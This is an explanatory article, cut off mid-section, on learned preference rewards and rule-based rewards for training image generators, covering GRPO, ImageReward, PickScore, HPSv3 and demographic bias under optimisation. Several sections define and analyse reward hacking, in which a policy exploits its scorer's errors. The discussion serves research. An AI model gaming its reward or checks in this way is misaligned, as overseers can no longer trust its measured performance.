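# Learned preference rewards and rule-based rewards for image generation, and where each stops being reliable

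## What a reward does in image generation, and the two kinds

Text-to-image generators are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture. Most current ones are diffusion models or flow models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to real images and teach a network to reverse the process. Flow models take a straighter path between image and noise. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the partly noised image at time t as x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1, where x_0 is a real image and x_1 is pure noise. The network learns to predict the direction x_1 − x_0, and a sampler follows that direction backwards to generate a picture. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open-weight generator often used in this research, takes 40 steps by default.

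Pre-training teaches a network to produce images like the ones in its training set. It does not reliably teach the network that "four giraffes" means four, or which of two acceptable images people would prefer. So developers add a second stage, in which a program gives each generated image a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the generator's weights so that later images score higher. A learned preference reward comes from a model trained on people's choices between images. A rule-based reward comes from a fixed rule applied to the output of a tool such as an object detector. Both kinds go wrong, though not always in the same way.

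### Three uses of a reward

The simplest way to use a reward is to generate n images for a prompt c, score them all and keep the best, without changing the generator. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) write this in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* as choosing the x_i with the highest r(x_i, c). A bad scorer does limited damage here because every candidate still comes from the unchanged generator.

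A second use needs a reward that is a differentiable network. Developers can compute how the score would change with each pixel and pass that gradient back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists two such methods: ReFL, which was introduced with ImageReward (a score learned from 137,000 human comparisons), and DRaFT. It also mentions an earlier hypothesis that these methods are more open to exploitation because they directly access the reward's gradient. A count of detected objects is a whole number and has no useful gradient, so this approach mostly suits learned scores.

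Reinforcement learning needs only the reward's numerical value, so it works with either kind of reward. It treats denoising as a series of decisions. At each step, the generator, called the policy, receives the prompt, the timestep and the current noisy image, and its action is to produce a slightly cleaner image. Only the finished image is given a reward.

Reinforcement learning depends on trying alternatives, but a flow model's sampler is deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding fresh noise at every step and adjusting the step so that the overall distribution of images stays the same. Each step then becomes a draw from a Gaussian distribution, whose probability is easy to calculate. The reward rose slowly when they added too little noise. When they added far too much, image quality broke down, the reward fell to zero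 and training failed. They also found that 10 denoising steps were enough for the images used in training, which made training more than four times faster. They kept the full 40 steps for actual use.

### Group-relative training

The algorithm in most of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models. The standard method before it, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network (the critic) to predict how much reward to expect, so that the policy can learn from doing better or worse than expected. GRPO drops the critic and uses the average of a group of samples as the expectation. For flow models *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the loop to a few lines:

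1. Take one prompt and generate G images for it, each from different starting noise.
2. Score every image.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the image's advantage.
4. Adjust the weights so that the steps leading to images with a positive advantage become more likely, and the steps leading to the others less likely.

```
A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1 … R_G)) / std(R_1 … R_G)
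```

Suppose four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. In step 4 the algorithm multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the denoising step's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. It clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1, which keeps one batch of images from changing the generator very much.

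Because images are compared only within one prompt, a scorer that gives low marks to every image for a hard prompt does no harm. Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier. Scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 produce exactly the same four advantages as the scores above, although the differences may be only noise in the scorer. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn in *GARDO* that reward models often give comparable images nearly identical scores, and that dividing by a tiny standard deviation then turns meaningless differences into strong training signals.

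Most versions of the objective add a term to hold the policy near a reference model, usually the generator as it was before this stage. Su and colleagues give the general form:

```
maximise over θ:   E( r(x, c) ) − β · KL( p_θ(·|c) ‖ p_ref(·|c) )
```

Here p_θ is the policy, p_ref is the reference model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. For flow models with added noise, the divergence at each step is the squared distance between the directions the two networks predict, times a factor that depends on the noise level.

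Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without the penalty on GenEval, which checks images with an object detector. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% in both cases. On a separate set of varied prompts, image quality as measured automatically by DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. Training took longer with the penalty, and Liu and colleagues say that certain prompts still showed reward hacking.

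It's worth being clear about what the penalty can't do. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form, which He and colleagues use in their analysis:

```
p_best(x) = p_ref(x) · exp( r(x) / β ) / Z
```

Z only makes the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model is equally likely to draw two images and one scores higher by 1, then with β at 0.5 the optimal policy draws the higher-scoring image about 7.4 times as often. This ratio is the same whether or not the image deserved the higher score. A larger β weakens the effects of mistaken and correct rewards by the same factor.

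### Learned rewards and rule-based rewards

A learned preference reward starts from people choosing between two images made for the same prompt. Developers fit a model that gives each image a single score, and they tie scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

```
P(people prefer image A to image B) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(r_A − r_B) ))
```

If images A and B have the same score, the formula gives an even chance that people prefer either one. If A scores 1 higher than B, it gives a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice people made. The loss is about 0.31 when the model scores the preferred image 1 higher than the other, and about 1.31 when it scores it 1 lower.

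This loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged, so an absolute score has no fixed meaning. The loss also doesn't directly make scores comparable across prompts, though GRPO needs only comparisons within a prompt. Nor does it directly constrain the scores of images unlike any in the comparison set. The model still scores those images, and nothing about the scores distinguishes them from any others.

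A rule-based reward applies a fixed calculation to the output of a perception tool. For counting, Liu and colleagues set the reward to 1 minus the relative error. If the prompt specifies four giraffes and the detector finds three, the reward is 0.75. A text reader can be used to check the words in a picture in the same way. Rule-based rewards are appealing because anyone can state exactly what earned the score. The boundary between the two kinds of reward isn't perfectly sharp. Hong and colleagues sort existing rewards into human-preference scores, object checks, and a third group from multimodal language models, which may answer a written question about the image or score it directly.

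"Rule-based" describes only the last step. Before the giraffes can be counted, a detector has to find them, and the detector is a neural network trained on labelled images, as is a text reader. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) groups object detectors with preference models as learned evaluators that make errors and that generators learn to exploit.

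Li and colleagues' alternative to a trained detector uses no trained model, so the reward doesn't depend on a detector's training data. Ordinary code separates the image into colour masks, joins neighbouring pixels into objects and classifies each object from measurements of its outline. Training on this reward raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 2.8% to 28.3% on their benchmark, and some of the gain carried over to ordinary prompts. But the code can handle only circles, squares and triangles in eight colours, so its score is not a full account of the picture. Even with so few shapes and colours, Li and colleagues multiply the training reward by a penalty factor to stop the generator from earning reward by meeting one easy requirement while ignoring the rest.

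### The claim about trusted range

In a December 2025 paper, He and colleagues introduce GARDO, a method that penalises only the scores that look untrustworthy. They argue that learned rewards such as ImageReward and the newer HPSv3 are "accurate only within their training data distribution" because they come from finite sets of human choices, while rule-based rewards evaluate specific attributes and miss the overall quality of a picture. With either kind, fine-tuning can quickly push the generator towards images outside the reward's "trusted support", where the score keeps rising while the pictures get worse.

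The claim that a preference model is accurate only within its finite training set is an inference from how developers build these scorers. Every trained model has a finite training set, and many work tolerably well some distance outside it. To measure how far a given preference model stays accurate, people have to check its scores on new images.

The claim also combines two failures that need different remedies. The first is a wrong score, which a preference model gives outside the range where it is reliable. A rule-based reward can give wrong scores too, because its detector is itself a trained model. The second is a correct score that ignores other flaws in the image. A counting rule can correctly reward a picture for containing four giraffes even though it is full of noise and smeared backgrounds. A better detector would not help, because the rule checks only the number of giraffes.

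*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly about language models, gives a similar account of how training makes the problem worse. Early in training, high reward goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, and superficial features come to dominate the score. Wang, Tian and colleagues include programmatic checks in this account because a check also gives the same score to many outputs of very different quality.

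"Outside the range" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one of them doesn't settle the others.

A learned scorer can become unreliable on new prompts and styles, even if the generator hasn't changed. If its training comparisons were mostly of photographs and fantasy art, it may have little basis for judging an infographic.

A learned scorer may also become less reliable as generators improve. When human comparisons use images from weak generators, many are between a broken picture and a less broken one, and a scorer trained on them may be poor at ranking two nearly flawless images. *DiT-Reward* (2026), which builds a reward model from a generator's internal representations, treats the HPDv3 set of human comparisons as its most important benchmark because the images in HPDv3 come from more recent generators than those in the other test sets.

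The last is the movement of the policy during training. An image from an unfamiliar generator may score too high or too low, with no special reason to expect either. Training differs because it selects for high scores, and so favours errors that make the score too high. Picking the best of n images has this effect weakly, and thousands of reinforcement learning updates have it much more strongly. A scorer could therefore rank a new generator's output well and still fail once a generator trains against it. *DiT-Reward* trained one policy on its own reward and another on HPSv3 with matched settings. Reward hacking appeared at a similar stage in both runs, and the paper marks step 1020 as a common reference point.

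### What counts as reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Two rewards are hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders by average reward. The paper's example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth one point. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the two rooms are worth more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true order, although it ignores the kitchen.

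This is a very strict standard. Over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem and explains informally that no interesting unhackable proxy exists on large enough sets of policies. On finite sets, such a proxy always exists under a condition that the same paper corrects. We should expect practically every image reward to be hackable in this sense, so the label can't be used to separate good rewards from bad ones.

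Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a more usable version, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. They first require the proxy to be a reasonable one: on the behaviour of some base policy, it must correlate positively with the true reward. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy R′ ends up with less true reward than the base policy had. The proxy is hackable if this happens at its optimum:

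```
J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)   for some π that maximises J(π, R′)
```

In a traffic simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys under normal human driving. Optimising it taught the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic ran fast while cars on the ramps waited. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward, and this bound gets worse as the policy moves away from the base policy. That gives some theoretical support for penalising such movement, although their bound uses a divergence other than KL.

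He and colleagues use this definition for images but leave out the correlation condition. Without it, the true reward with its sign flipped counts as a hackable proxy, even though nobody would have trusted it.

The image literature uses the term "reward hacking" even more loosely. Liu and colleagues apply it whenever the reward increases while image quality or diversity declines. That includes a generator that improves a lot and then loses half of the gain as its reward keeps rising, which Laidlaw and colleagues would not count as reward hacking because the generator is still better than where it started.

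Neither version is directly measurable, because nobody has the true reward. Researchers use held-out metrics instead, but most of those are also learned scores. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore, another learned preference reward, without a KL penalty, all their quality metrics rose, which they attribute to overlap between PickScore and the metrics. But the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. The formal definitions could also miss this loss of variety if the true reward scores pictures one at a time. J is then an average over single images, so a generator that repeats one excellent picture scores as well as one that draws a hundred different, equally good ones.

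## ImageReward: a score learned from 137,000 human comparisons

Before 2023, researchers usually compared image generators using automatic scores that hadn't been fitted to people's opinions of generated images. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones, regardless of the prompt. CLIP uses a pair of neural networks to turn an image and a caption into vectors, and the similarity of the vectors roughly indicates whether the image matches the text. In *ImageReward* (2023), Xu, Liu and colleagues instead fitted a scorer to human rankings, and called it the first general-purpose preference reward for text-to-image generation.

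### Prompts, pictures and annotators

The prompts came from *DiffusionDB* (2022), a public collection of prompts that users typed on the Stable Diffusion Discord server and the pictures they got back. It held 1.8 million prompts, far more than Xu and colleagues could annotate, so they selected 10,000 to cover many kinds of request. They converted each prompt to a vector, linked it to its 150 nearest neighbours, and picked prompts one at a time. Each selected prompt had four to nine pictures already in the collection. ImageReward therefore learned from a single family of generators, as it stood in 2022.

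The selection leans towards portraits and art. Of the 8,878 prompts with valid annotations, 3,360 are about people and 2,407 fall under arts. DiffusionDB's prompts also share a style. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found the name of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski in about 15% of them, and "artstation", a website for digital artists, in 28.5%.

Xu and colleagues hired annotators through a data-labelling company and rejected candidates whose choices in a trial agreed too little with the researchers' own. Annotators first sorted each prompt into a category and flagged unclear or offensive ones. They then rated every picture from 1 to 7 for overall quality, match with the prompt and fidelity (for example, whether a unicorn has one horn), and ticked boxes for faults such as blur. Finally, they ranked the pictures by dragging them into five slots that held at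 most two each. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the ratings.

Xu and colleagues wrote a guide for annotators on how to handle trade-offs. In most cases, annotators were to rank a more realistic and less harmful picture above one that matched the text better, unless the match was clearly better and the other faults were slight. ImageReward's scores therefore partly reflect this policy rather than the annotators' own taste. The most common fault by far was a malformed or missing body part, which annotators marked in about 21% of pictures, so many of the comparisons were probably between broken and intact anatomy.

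Two months of this work produced 136,892 compared pairs. One annotator ranked the pictures for each prompt, and inspectors checked the result. Even with the guide, people often disagreed. On 40 separate prompts with 778 pairs, two annotators agreed on the better picture 65.3% of the time and two researchers agreed 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### From rankings to one score

ImageReward starts from BLIP, a vision-language model pretrained to relate pictures to captions. BLIP's text network uses cross-attention to draw on the picture's features while it processes the prompt, whereas CLIP encodes the picture and the text separately and compares them only at the end. ImageReward adds a small network that turns BLIP's combined features into one number.

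Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss from the previous section to every pair of pictures that a ranking puts in order. A ranking of k pictures without ties gives k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so nine pictures give 36. The figure of 137,000 comparisons somewhat overstates the amount of independent data, because the comparisons come from 8,878 rankings and pairs from the same ranking aren't independent.

The model overfitted quickly, and Xu and colleagues got the best results by freezing 70% of the transformer layers. On 6,399 test pairs, ImageReward picked the annotator's choice 65.14% of the time, compared with 54.82% for CLIP, 57.76% for BLIP without the extra training, and 57.35% for an aesthetic predictor that scores pictures without using the prompt. The annotators for the test prompts agreed with the researchers more than most annotators did, so the test labels were probably a little cleaner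 than the training labels.

ImageReward's 65% accuracy is close to the 65.3% agreement between annotators, so it predicts an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator would. A scorer might still do better. If every pair of pictures divided people in the same proportion, 65.3% agreement would imply a split of about 78 to 22, and a scorer that always chose the majority's favorite would be right 78% of the time. If people were unanimous about some pairs and evenly divided over the rest, no scorer could exceed about 65%. The real ceiling is somewhere between the two. Agreement also depends on which pictures are compared. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed 65.2% of the time when the pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, but 93.1% of the time when one came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a weaker generator. A preference model's accuracy is therefore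 hard to interpret unless we know how similar the pictures were.

Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 8,000 prompts raised ImageReward's accuracy only from 63.07% to 65.14%. With all 8,000 prompts, a version that used CLIP instead of BLIP reached 62.98%, so the choice of base model mattered about as much as the eightfold increase in data.

Some evidence suggests that the score also works on generators outside the training data. Xu and colleagues ranked pictures from six generators on 100 user prompts, and ImageReward's average scores put the generators in the same order. The six included DALL·E 2 and CogView 2, whose pictures were not in the training set. CLIP's order correlated with the human one at 0.60, and FID's at 0.09. This evidence is limited because the test covered only six generators and the human judges were the researchers.

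A prompt like one from Xu and colleagues might ask for a small red cottage by a lake at dusk, with lanterns on the porch and two swans. A detector can look for the swans, but nobody has written a rule for whether the light looks like dusk or the picture is coherent. The annotators' rankings cover all of this at once. When Xu and colleagues blended ImageReward with CLIP or the aesthetic predictor, accuracy rose only slightly, which suggests that ImageReward already captured most of what those scores could contribute. Annotators also preferred ImageReward's selections from larger batches to CLIP's 69.3% of the time, and to random ones 77.1% of the time. However, a single score doesn't show which qualities raised it, and a beautiful picture with three swans might still score well.

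### ReFL: training through the reward's gradient

Picking the best of many pictures takes a lot of compute, so Xu and colleagues also wanted to improve the generator itself. Reinforcement learning for language models needs the probability of a whole output, and they saw no way to get that from a diffusion model. (Flow-GRPO's method of adding noise at each step came two years later.) But ImageReward is a differentiable network, so its gradient was available.

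Their method, Reward Feedback Learning or ReFL, depends on an observation about unfinished pictures. At any point in denoising, the generator can skip ahead and guess the final picture. Xu and colleagues scored these guesses throughout a 40-step run. Up to step 15 every guess scored badly. Good pictures began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the scores generally separated the good from the bad. Training could therefore use a guess made late in the process and leave the earlier steps out of the gradient. One round goes like this:

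1. Update the generator on a real captioned image with the ordinary pre-training loss.
2. Take a prompt, start from noise, and denoise without tracking gradients up to a randomly chosen point in the last ten steps.
3. Take one more step while tracking gradients, and guess the finished picture from there.
4. Score that picture with ImageReward and convert the score to a loss.
5. Pass the gradient of the loss back through the scorer and the picture to the generator's weights, and update them.

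Training on only the last step was unstable and gave bad results, so step 2 picks the point at random. The pre-training loss in step 1 and the small weight on the reward loss (0.001) are meant to slow overfitting. They act similarly to the KL penalty, but they keep the generator close to real captioned images rather than close to an earlier version of itself.

Xu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and asked people to rank the results on 466 user prompts and 90 deliberately difficult ones. People preferred the ReFL version to the original 58.8% of the time on the user prompts and 58.5% on the difficult ones. An older approach, which adds high-scoring pictures to the training data and labels low-scoring ones as "weird", reached 55.2% and 51.7%.

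Another method in the comparison, RAFT, did much worse. It generates ten pictures for each prompt, keeps those that ImageReward scores highest, trains the generator on them and repeats. Its win rate on user prompts against the original generator was 49.9% after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. It looks like an early case of optimizing too heavily for a reward, but repeated training on a generator's own output can damage it even when the scorer is sound, so the decline alone doesn't show that ImageReward was at fault.

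In a further comparison, ImageReward's predictions stayed close to human preferences under moderate optimization. The original generator averaged 0.11 on ImageReward for user prompts, the ReFL version 0.61, and the best of 64 pictures from the original 1.34. Applied to these scores, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would prefer the ReFL pictures to the originals about 62% of the time and the best-of-64 pictures about 77% of the time. The observed figures were 58.4% and 73.3%, so ImageReward was slightly too optimistic in both cases. Selection from the unchanged generator also beat tuning comfortably, but it required generating 64 pictures for each one kept.

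### PickScore and HPSv2

Two other preference rewards, PickScore and HPSv2, appeared in the same year, and both are versions of CLIP. In *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues trained PickScore on 583,747 choices by 4,375 users of a web app, who typed their own prompts and picked between pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL variants and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. Wu and colleagues' dataset for HPSv2 has 798,090 choices by paid annotators on pictures from nine generators plus real photographs, although the training portion covers only four of the generators. They had ChatGPT rewrite DiffusionDB's prompts to remove most of the style words. The next section covers HPSv2's successor, HPSv3.

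Collecting preferences from the people who wrote the prompts made a difference. PickScore matched users' choices 70.5% of the time, while friends and colleagues of the researchers, judging the same pictures, matched them 68.0% of the time. Random guessing would score 56.8% because the scoring gives credit for ties. Kirstain and colleagues are cautious about this "superhuman" result because the human judges didn't know what the user had in mind, while PickScore had learned from choices made by people judging images for their own prompts.

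On Pick-a-Pic's test, ImageReward got only 61.1%. On ImageReward's own test the order was reversed, with 65.1% for ImageReward and 62.8% for PickScore. The two tests count ties differently, so scores on one can't be compared with scores on the other, but each model beat the other on data collected in the same way as its training data. There is no general "human preference" for either model to learn. A shared score also averages over differences between individuals. Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses its 631 most active users to fit rewards to individual people.

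### Lower scores for more detailed pictures

In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (ICCV 2025), Ba, Zhang and colleagues argued that these scorers had fallen behind the generators. They took 800 short prompts from DiffusionDB and COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and used language models to add detail about style, light and texture without changing the subject. They then made pictures from both versions of each prompt with six generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.1-dev. For every generator, the pictures made from refined prompts got lower average scores from CLIP, BLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, but higher ones from the aesthetic predictor. Ba and colleagues call this a scoring paradox.

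ImageReward's average fell by 0.266 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (from 0.188 to −0.078), but by only 0.015 for FLUX.1-dev (from 0.982 to 0.967). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first gap means a 57% chance that people prefer the plainer picture, and the second means a 50.4% chance, almost an even split.

Their explanation uses information theory. They divide the information in a picture v into the part it shares with the text t and the part the text doesn't mention, and they approximate CLIP's similarity score like this:

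```
I(v) = I(v; t) + I(v | t)

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √( I(t) · I(v) )
```

If a prompt carries 10 units of information and the picture contains all of them plus 10 of its own, the picture scores 10/√(10 · 20), or about 0.71. If it adds 30 units instead, it scores 0.5, although it matches the prompt just as well. Extra detail increases only the denominator, so it can only lower the score.

This explanation is plausible for CLIP, but Ba and colleagues assert the approximation without deriving it from how CLIP works. It fits ImageReward less well, because ImageReward doesn't compare two separate vectors. It also implies that scores should drop once generators are good enough to fill a picture with detail, yet ImageReward's largest drop came with the weakest generator. A simpler explanation for that drop is that Stable Diffusion 1.5 depicted the subject less faithfully when the prompt got long,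 in which case the lower score was deserved.

Their remedy is the ICT score, for "image-contained-text", which measures how much of the prompt appears in the picture and ignores whatever else is there. They built 360,000 sets of three pictures. The first two are a rejected and a preferred picture from Pick-a-Pic, and the third is a new one that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made from a refined prompt. The training labels for the short prompt are:

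```
C(I, P) = min( CLIP(I, P) / θ, 1 )

refined picture:     1
preferred picture:   C(preferred, P)
rejected picture:    the smaller of C(rejected, P) and the preferred picture's label
```

The threshold θ caps the label, so once a picture covers the prompt, further detail does not lower it. CLIP was trained to reproduce these labels. Because its score stops rising at the cap, a second model, HP, was trained to rank the three pictures without using the prompt, and the two scores were multiplied.

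The combined scorer reached 88.84% accuracy on their test, against 79.04% for PickScore. Most of that lead comes from comparisons with the refined picture, which counts as the best of the three by construction. The combined scorer got 100% on these, but a scorer could do that by learning to recognise the look of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. On the pairs where people had voted, PickScore was right 74.8% of the time and the combined scorer 66.4%. Even ImageReward placed the refined picture above the preferred Pick-a-Pic picture 58% of the time. The older scorers apparently gave higher scores, on average, to pictures from a better generation of generators, but still gave lower scores for added detail when the generator stayed the same.

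Ba and colleagues' own results with the ICT model are evidence against their suggestion that the architecture is to blame. The model has the same pair of encoders as PickScore and multiplies their outputs in the same way, yet its average score rose with refined prompts for five of the six generators. New training data and labels were enough to remove most of the effect.

The original training pictures seem a more likely cause. Ba and colleagues point out that the older datasets consist mostly of lower-quality images. In both ImageReward's data and Pick-a-Pic, people also compared pictures made for the same prompt, so those sets contain no votes between a plain picture and one made from a richer version of the prompt. There is little sign that annotators disliked detail. Xu and colleagues found that ratings generally rose with the share of a prompt made up of phrases such as "highly detailed",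 although the annotators were judging the pictures against prompts that included those phrases.

The experiment doesn't establish that the lower scores were mistakes, because it didn't include a human vote between the plain and refined pictures. Someone who asks for a cat may not want an elaborate background. A check of 1,000 items found that 95% of the refined pictures met the requirements, but it didn't measure whether people liked them better. The aesthetic predictor doesn't settle this either, because it is also a learned score.

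Ba and colleagues had ten annotators compare pictures for 300 prompts to test generators tuned with their scores. The annotators preferred Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo tuned on the combined score to the untuned version 67.3% of the time, and to a version tuned on PickScore 71.4% of the time. They preferred the version tuned on ICT alone to the untuned one 56.2% of the time, and the version tuned on HP alone 70.9% of the time. The combined score is a better training target for this generator than PickScore, but most of the benefit seems to come from HP, which ignores the prompt, rather than from ICT, which corrects for extra detail.

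### Sexualised pictures and changed faces

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, Princeton and Harvard, April 2026) examined what else changes in a picture when its score goes up. It used ReNO, which adjusts the starting noise and leaves the generator's weights alone. ReNO scores the picture, computes how the score would change with each value in the noise, nudges the noise in the direction that raises the score, and repeats this 100 times. The generators were SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a one-step version of PixArt-α, which all turn noise into a finished picture in a single pass.

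The rewards were ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP and the aesthetic predictor. The baseline was "Incompression", a formula based on the amount of fine detail in a picture. The formula uses no training data.

They tested for sexualised content using prompts that contained none, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", and varied the gender, race and activity. They ran a classifier for explicit material on each picture before and after optimisation, and also measured how much of the visible person was bare skin, excluding the face. Raising PickScore had the largest effect, increasing the share of pictures classified as explicit by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The increase in exposed skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men.

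The second experiment needed pictures of people of different races and genders, made from prompts that mention neither. Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, a Black woman from the prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". They then raised each reward and checked whether the person's apparent race or gender had changed, by comparing CLIP's vector for the picture with average vectors for people in the Chicago Face Database, who had reported their own race and gender. The table gives the share of pictures that ended in each category, across 1,800 starting pictures.

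| Reward raised | Black to White | White to White | Female to male |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 86.1% | 99.1% | 16.2% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 96.7% | 38.6% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 86.6% | 25.8% |
| Incompression | 10.4% | 90.3% | 8.8% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 78.4% | 11.1% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.7% | 63.6% | 8.3% |

The baseline matters because the starting noise came from a delicate search, and almost any disturbance might return the picture to the generator's default doctor. Incompression turned about one in ten Black subjects White, so disturbance alone doesn't explain why ImageReward turned four in five. Incompression may have changed the pictures less, but PickScore changed them enough to remove people's clothes and still turned only 8% of Black subjects White. When Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered ImageReward's score instead of raising it, 21% of Black subjects became White.

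One weakness of the measurement is its reliance on CLIP, which helped to find the starting noise, served as one of the rewards, is the base of three others (PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor), and classified the results. Optimisation against a CLIP-based score could in principle shift a picture's CLIP vector more than it changes the face a person would see. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the example pictures show different people, and ImageReward, which is built on BLIP, had nearly as large an effect as HPSv2. But a sample of human labels would have been a useful check.

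They also scored existing sets of matched pictures that differ mainly in the person's race or gender. ImageReward and HPSv2 ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest on average, even when the prompt asked for "a dishonest person". For occupations, the gap between men's and women's scores tended to follow US employment statistics, and it was smaller when the picture included a uniform or workplace. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that the matched pictures also differ in details such as earrings and backgrounds. Still, the scores differ before any optimisation, so it is hard to dismiss the changed faces as an artefact of ReNO.

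Comparing the rewards helps narrow down the cause but doesn't settle it. HPSv2 and PickScore both start from CLIP and behave very differently, while HPSv2 and ImageReward start from different base models and behave alike. So the base architecture can't be the main reason for the change in race, though plain CLIP shows some of it and may pass some on. HPSv2 and ImageReward do both use DiffusionDB prompts and paid annotators. PickScore's data came from a public web app, and Kirstain and colleagues filtered explicit prompts but admitted that some remained. ImageReward's annotators, by contrast, had instructions to rank harmful pictures lower. This difference could explain why PickScore is the worst for sexualised content.

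Determining how much of the bias comes from the pictures and how much from the annotators would take another experiment, such as having new people vote on the same pairs. If White people were better lit or less distorted in the training pictures, even fair-minded annotators could have produced a biased scorer. But Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found gender and racial preferences in the HPSv2 and PickScore datasets, so the votes probably contribute something. In that case, the scorer is correctly reproducing its training data, even on ordinary prompts such as a doctor in a hospital, and a method that discounts scores only for unfamiliar pictures would not correct the bias.

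The study doesn't measure how much of this applies to a generator whose weights are trained on these rewards. ReNO follows the gradient for one image at a time, without a reference model to constrain it, and Abdel Magid and colleagues left other training methods for later work.

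## HPSv3: a wider training set, and its limits on newer images

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 were trained mainly on images from Stable Diffusion and its variants, but by 2025 researchers were applying them to newer generators with quite different designs. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) responded by collecting HPDv3, a dataset of comparisons covering a much wider range of quality, from the crude output of early generators to good photographs. They then trained the HPSv3 scorer on it.

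### What went into HPDv3

HPDv3 holds 1.08 million images with prompts and 1.17 million comparisons between them.

| Source | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 331,955 | 31% |
| HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2 | 327,763 | 30% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, FLUX.1-dev, Kolors, HunyuanDiT, Infinity | 270,117 | 25% |
| Older generators, including GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.4 and 2 | 99,880 | 9% |
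| Photographs | 57,759 | 5% |
| CogView4 and PixArt-Σ (for testing only) | 800 | under 0.1% |

Three-fifths of the images come from Midjourney or the older dataset, and about a quarter come from the named newer generators. Midjourney, a commercial generator, gives users four images for each prompt, and Ma and colleagues collected the users' choices from its Discord server.

The photographs are meant to mark the top of the scale. Ma and colleagues gathered about five million images from the internet and picked the best in each of 12 categories with an aesthetic predictor, which they first had to retrain because the open-source version strongly preferred oil paintings. A vision-language model then wrote a caption for each photograph, and generators made pictures from the captions, so people could compare a photograph with generated pictures of the same scene. The photograph has an advantage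 in these comparisons because the caption was written to describe it.

Before starting, each annotator had to match the verdict of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, drawn from a set of 600 that twenty artists had labelled. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each new pair. Average agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for HPDv2.

For training, Ma and colleagues kept only the annotated pairs with a confidence of at least 0.95. (In one example, eight of nine annotators agreed and the confidence was 0.98.) This makes the labels cleaner but discards the close calls. The annotated pairs also compare images from different generators, or a generated image with a photograph. In GRPO, the scorer instead has to rank several images that one generator made from one prompt, and these are often close calls. The Midjourney choices are nearer to that task.

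### A larger base model and a softer loss

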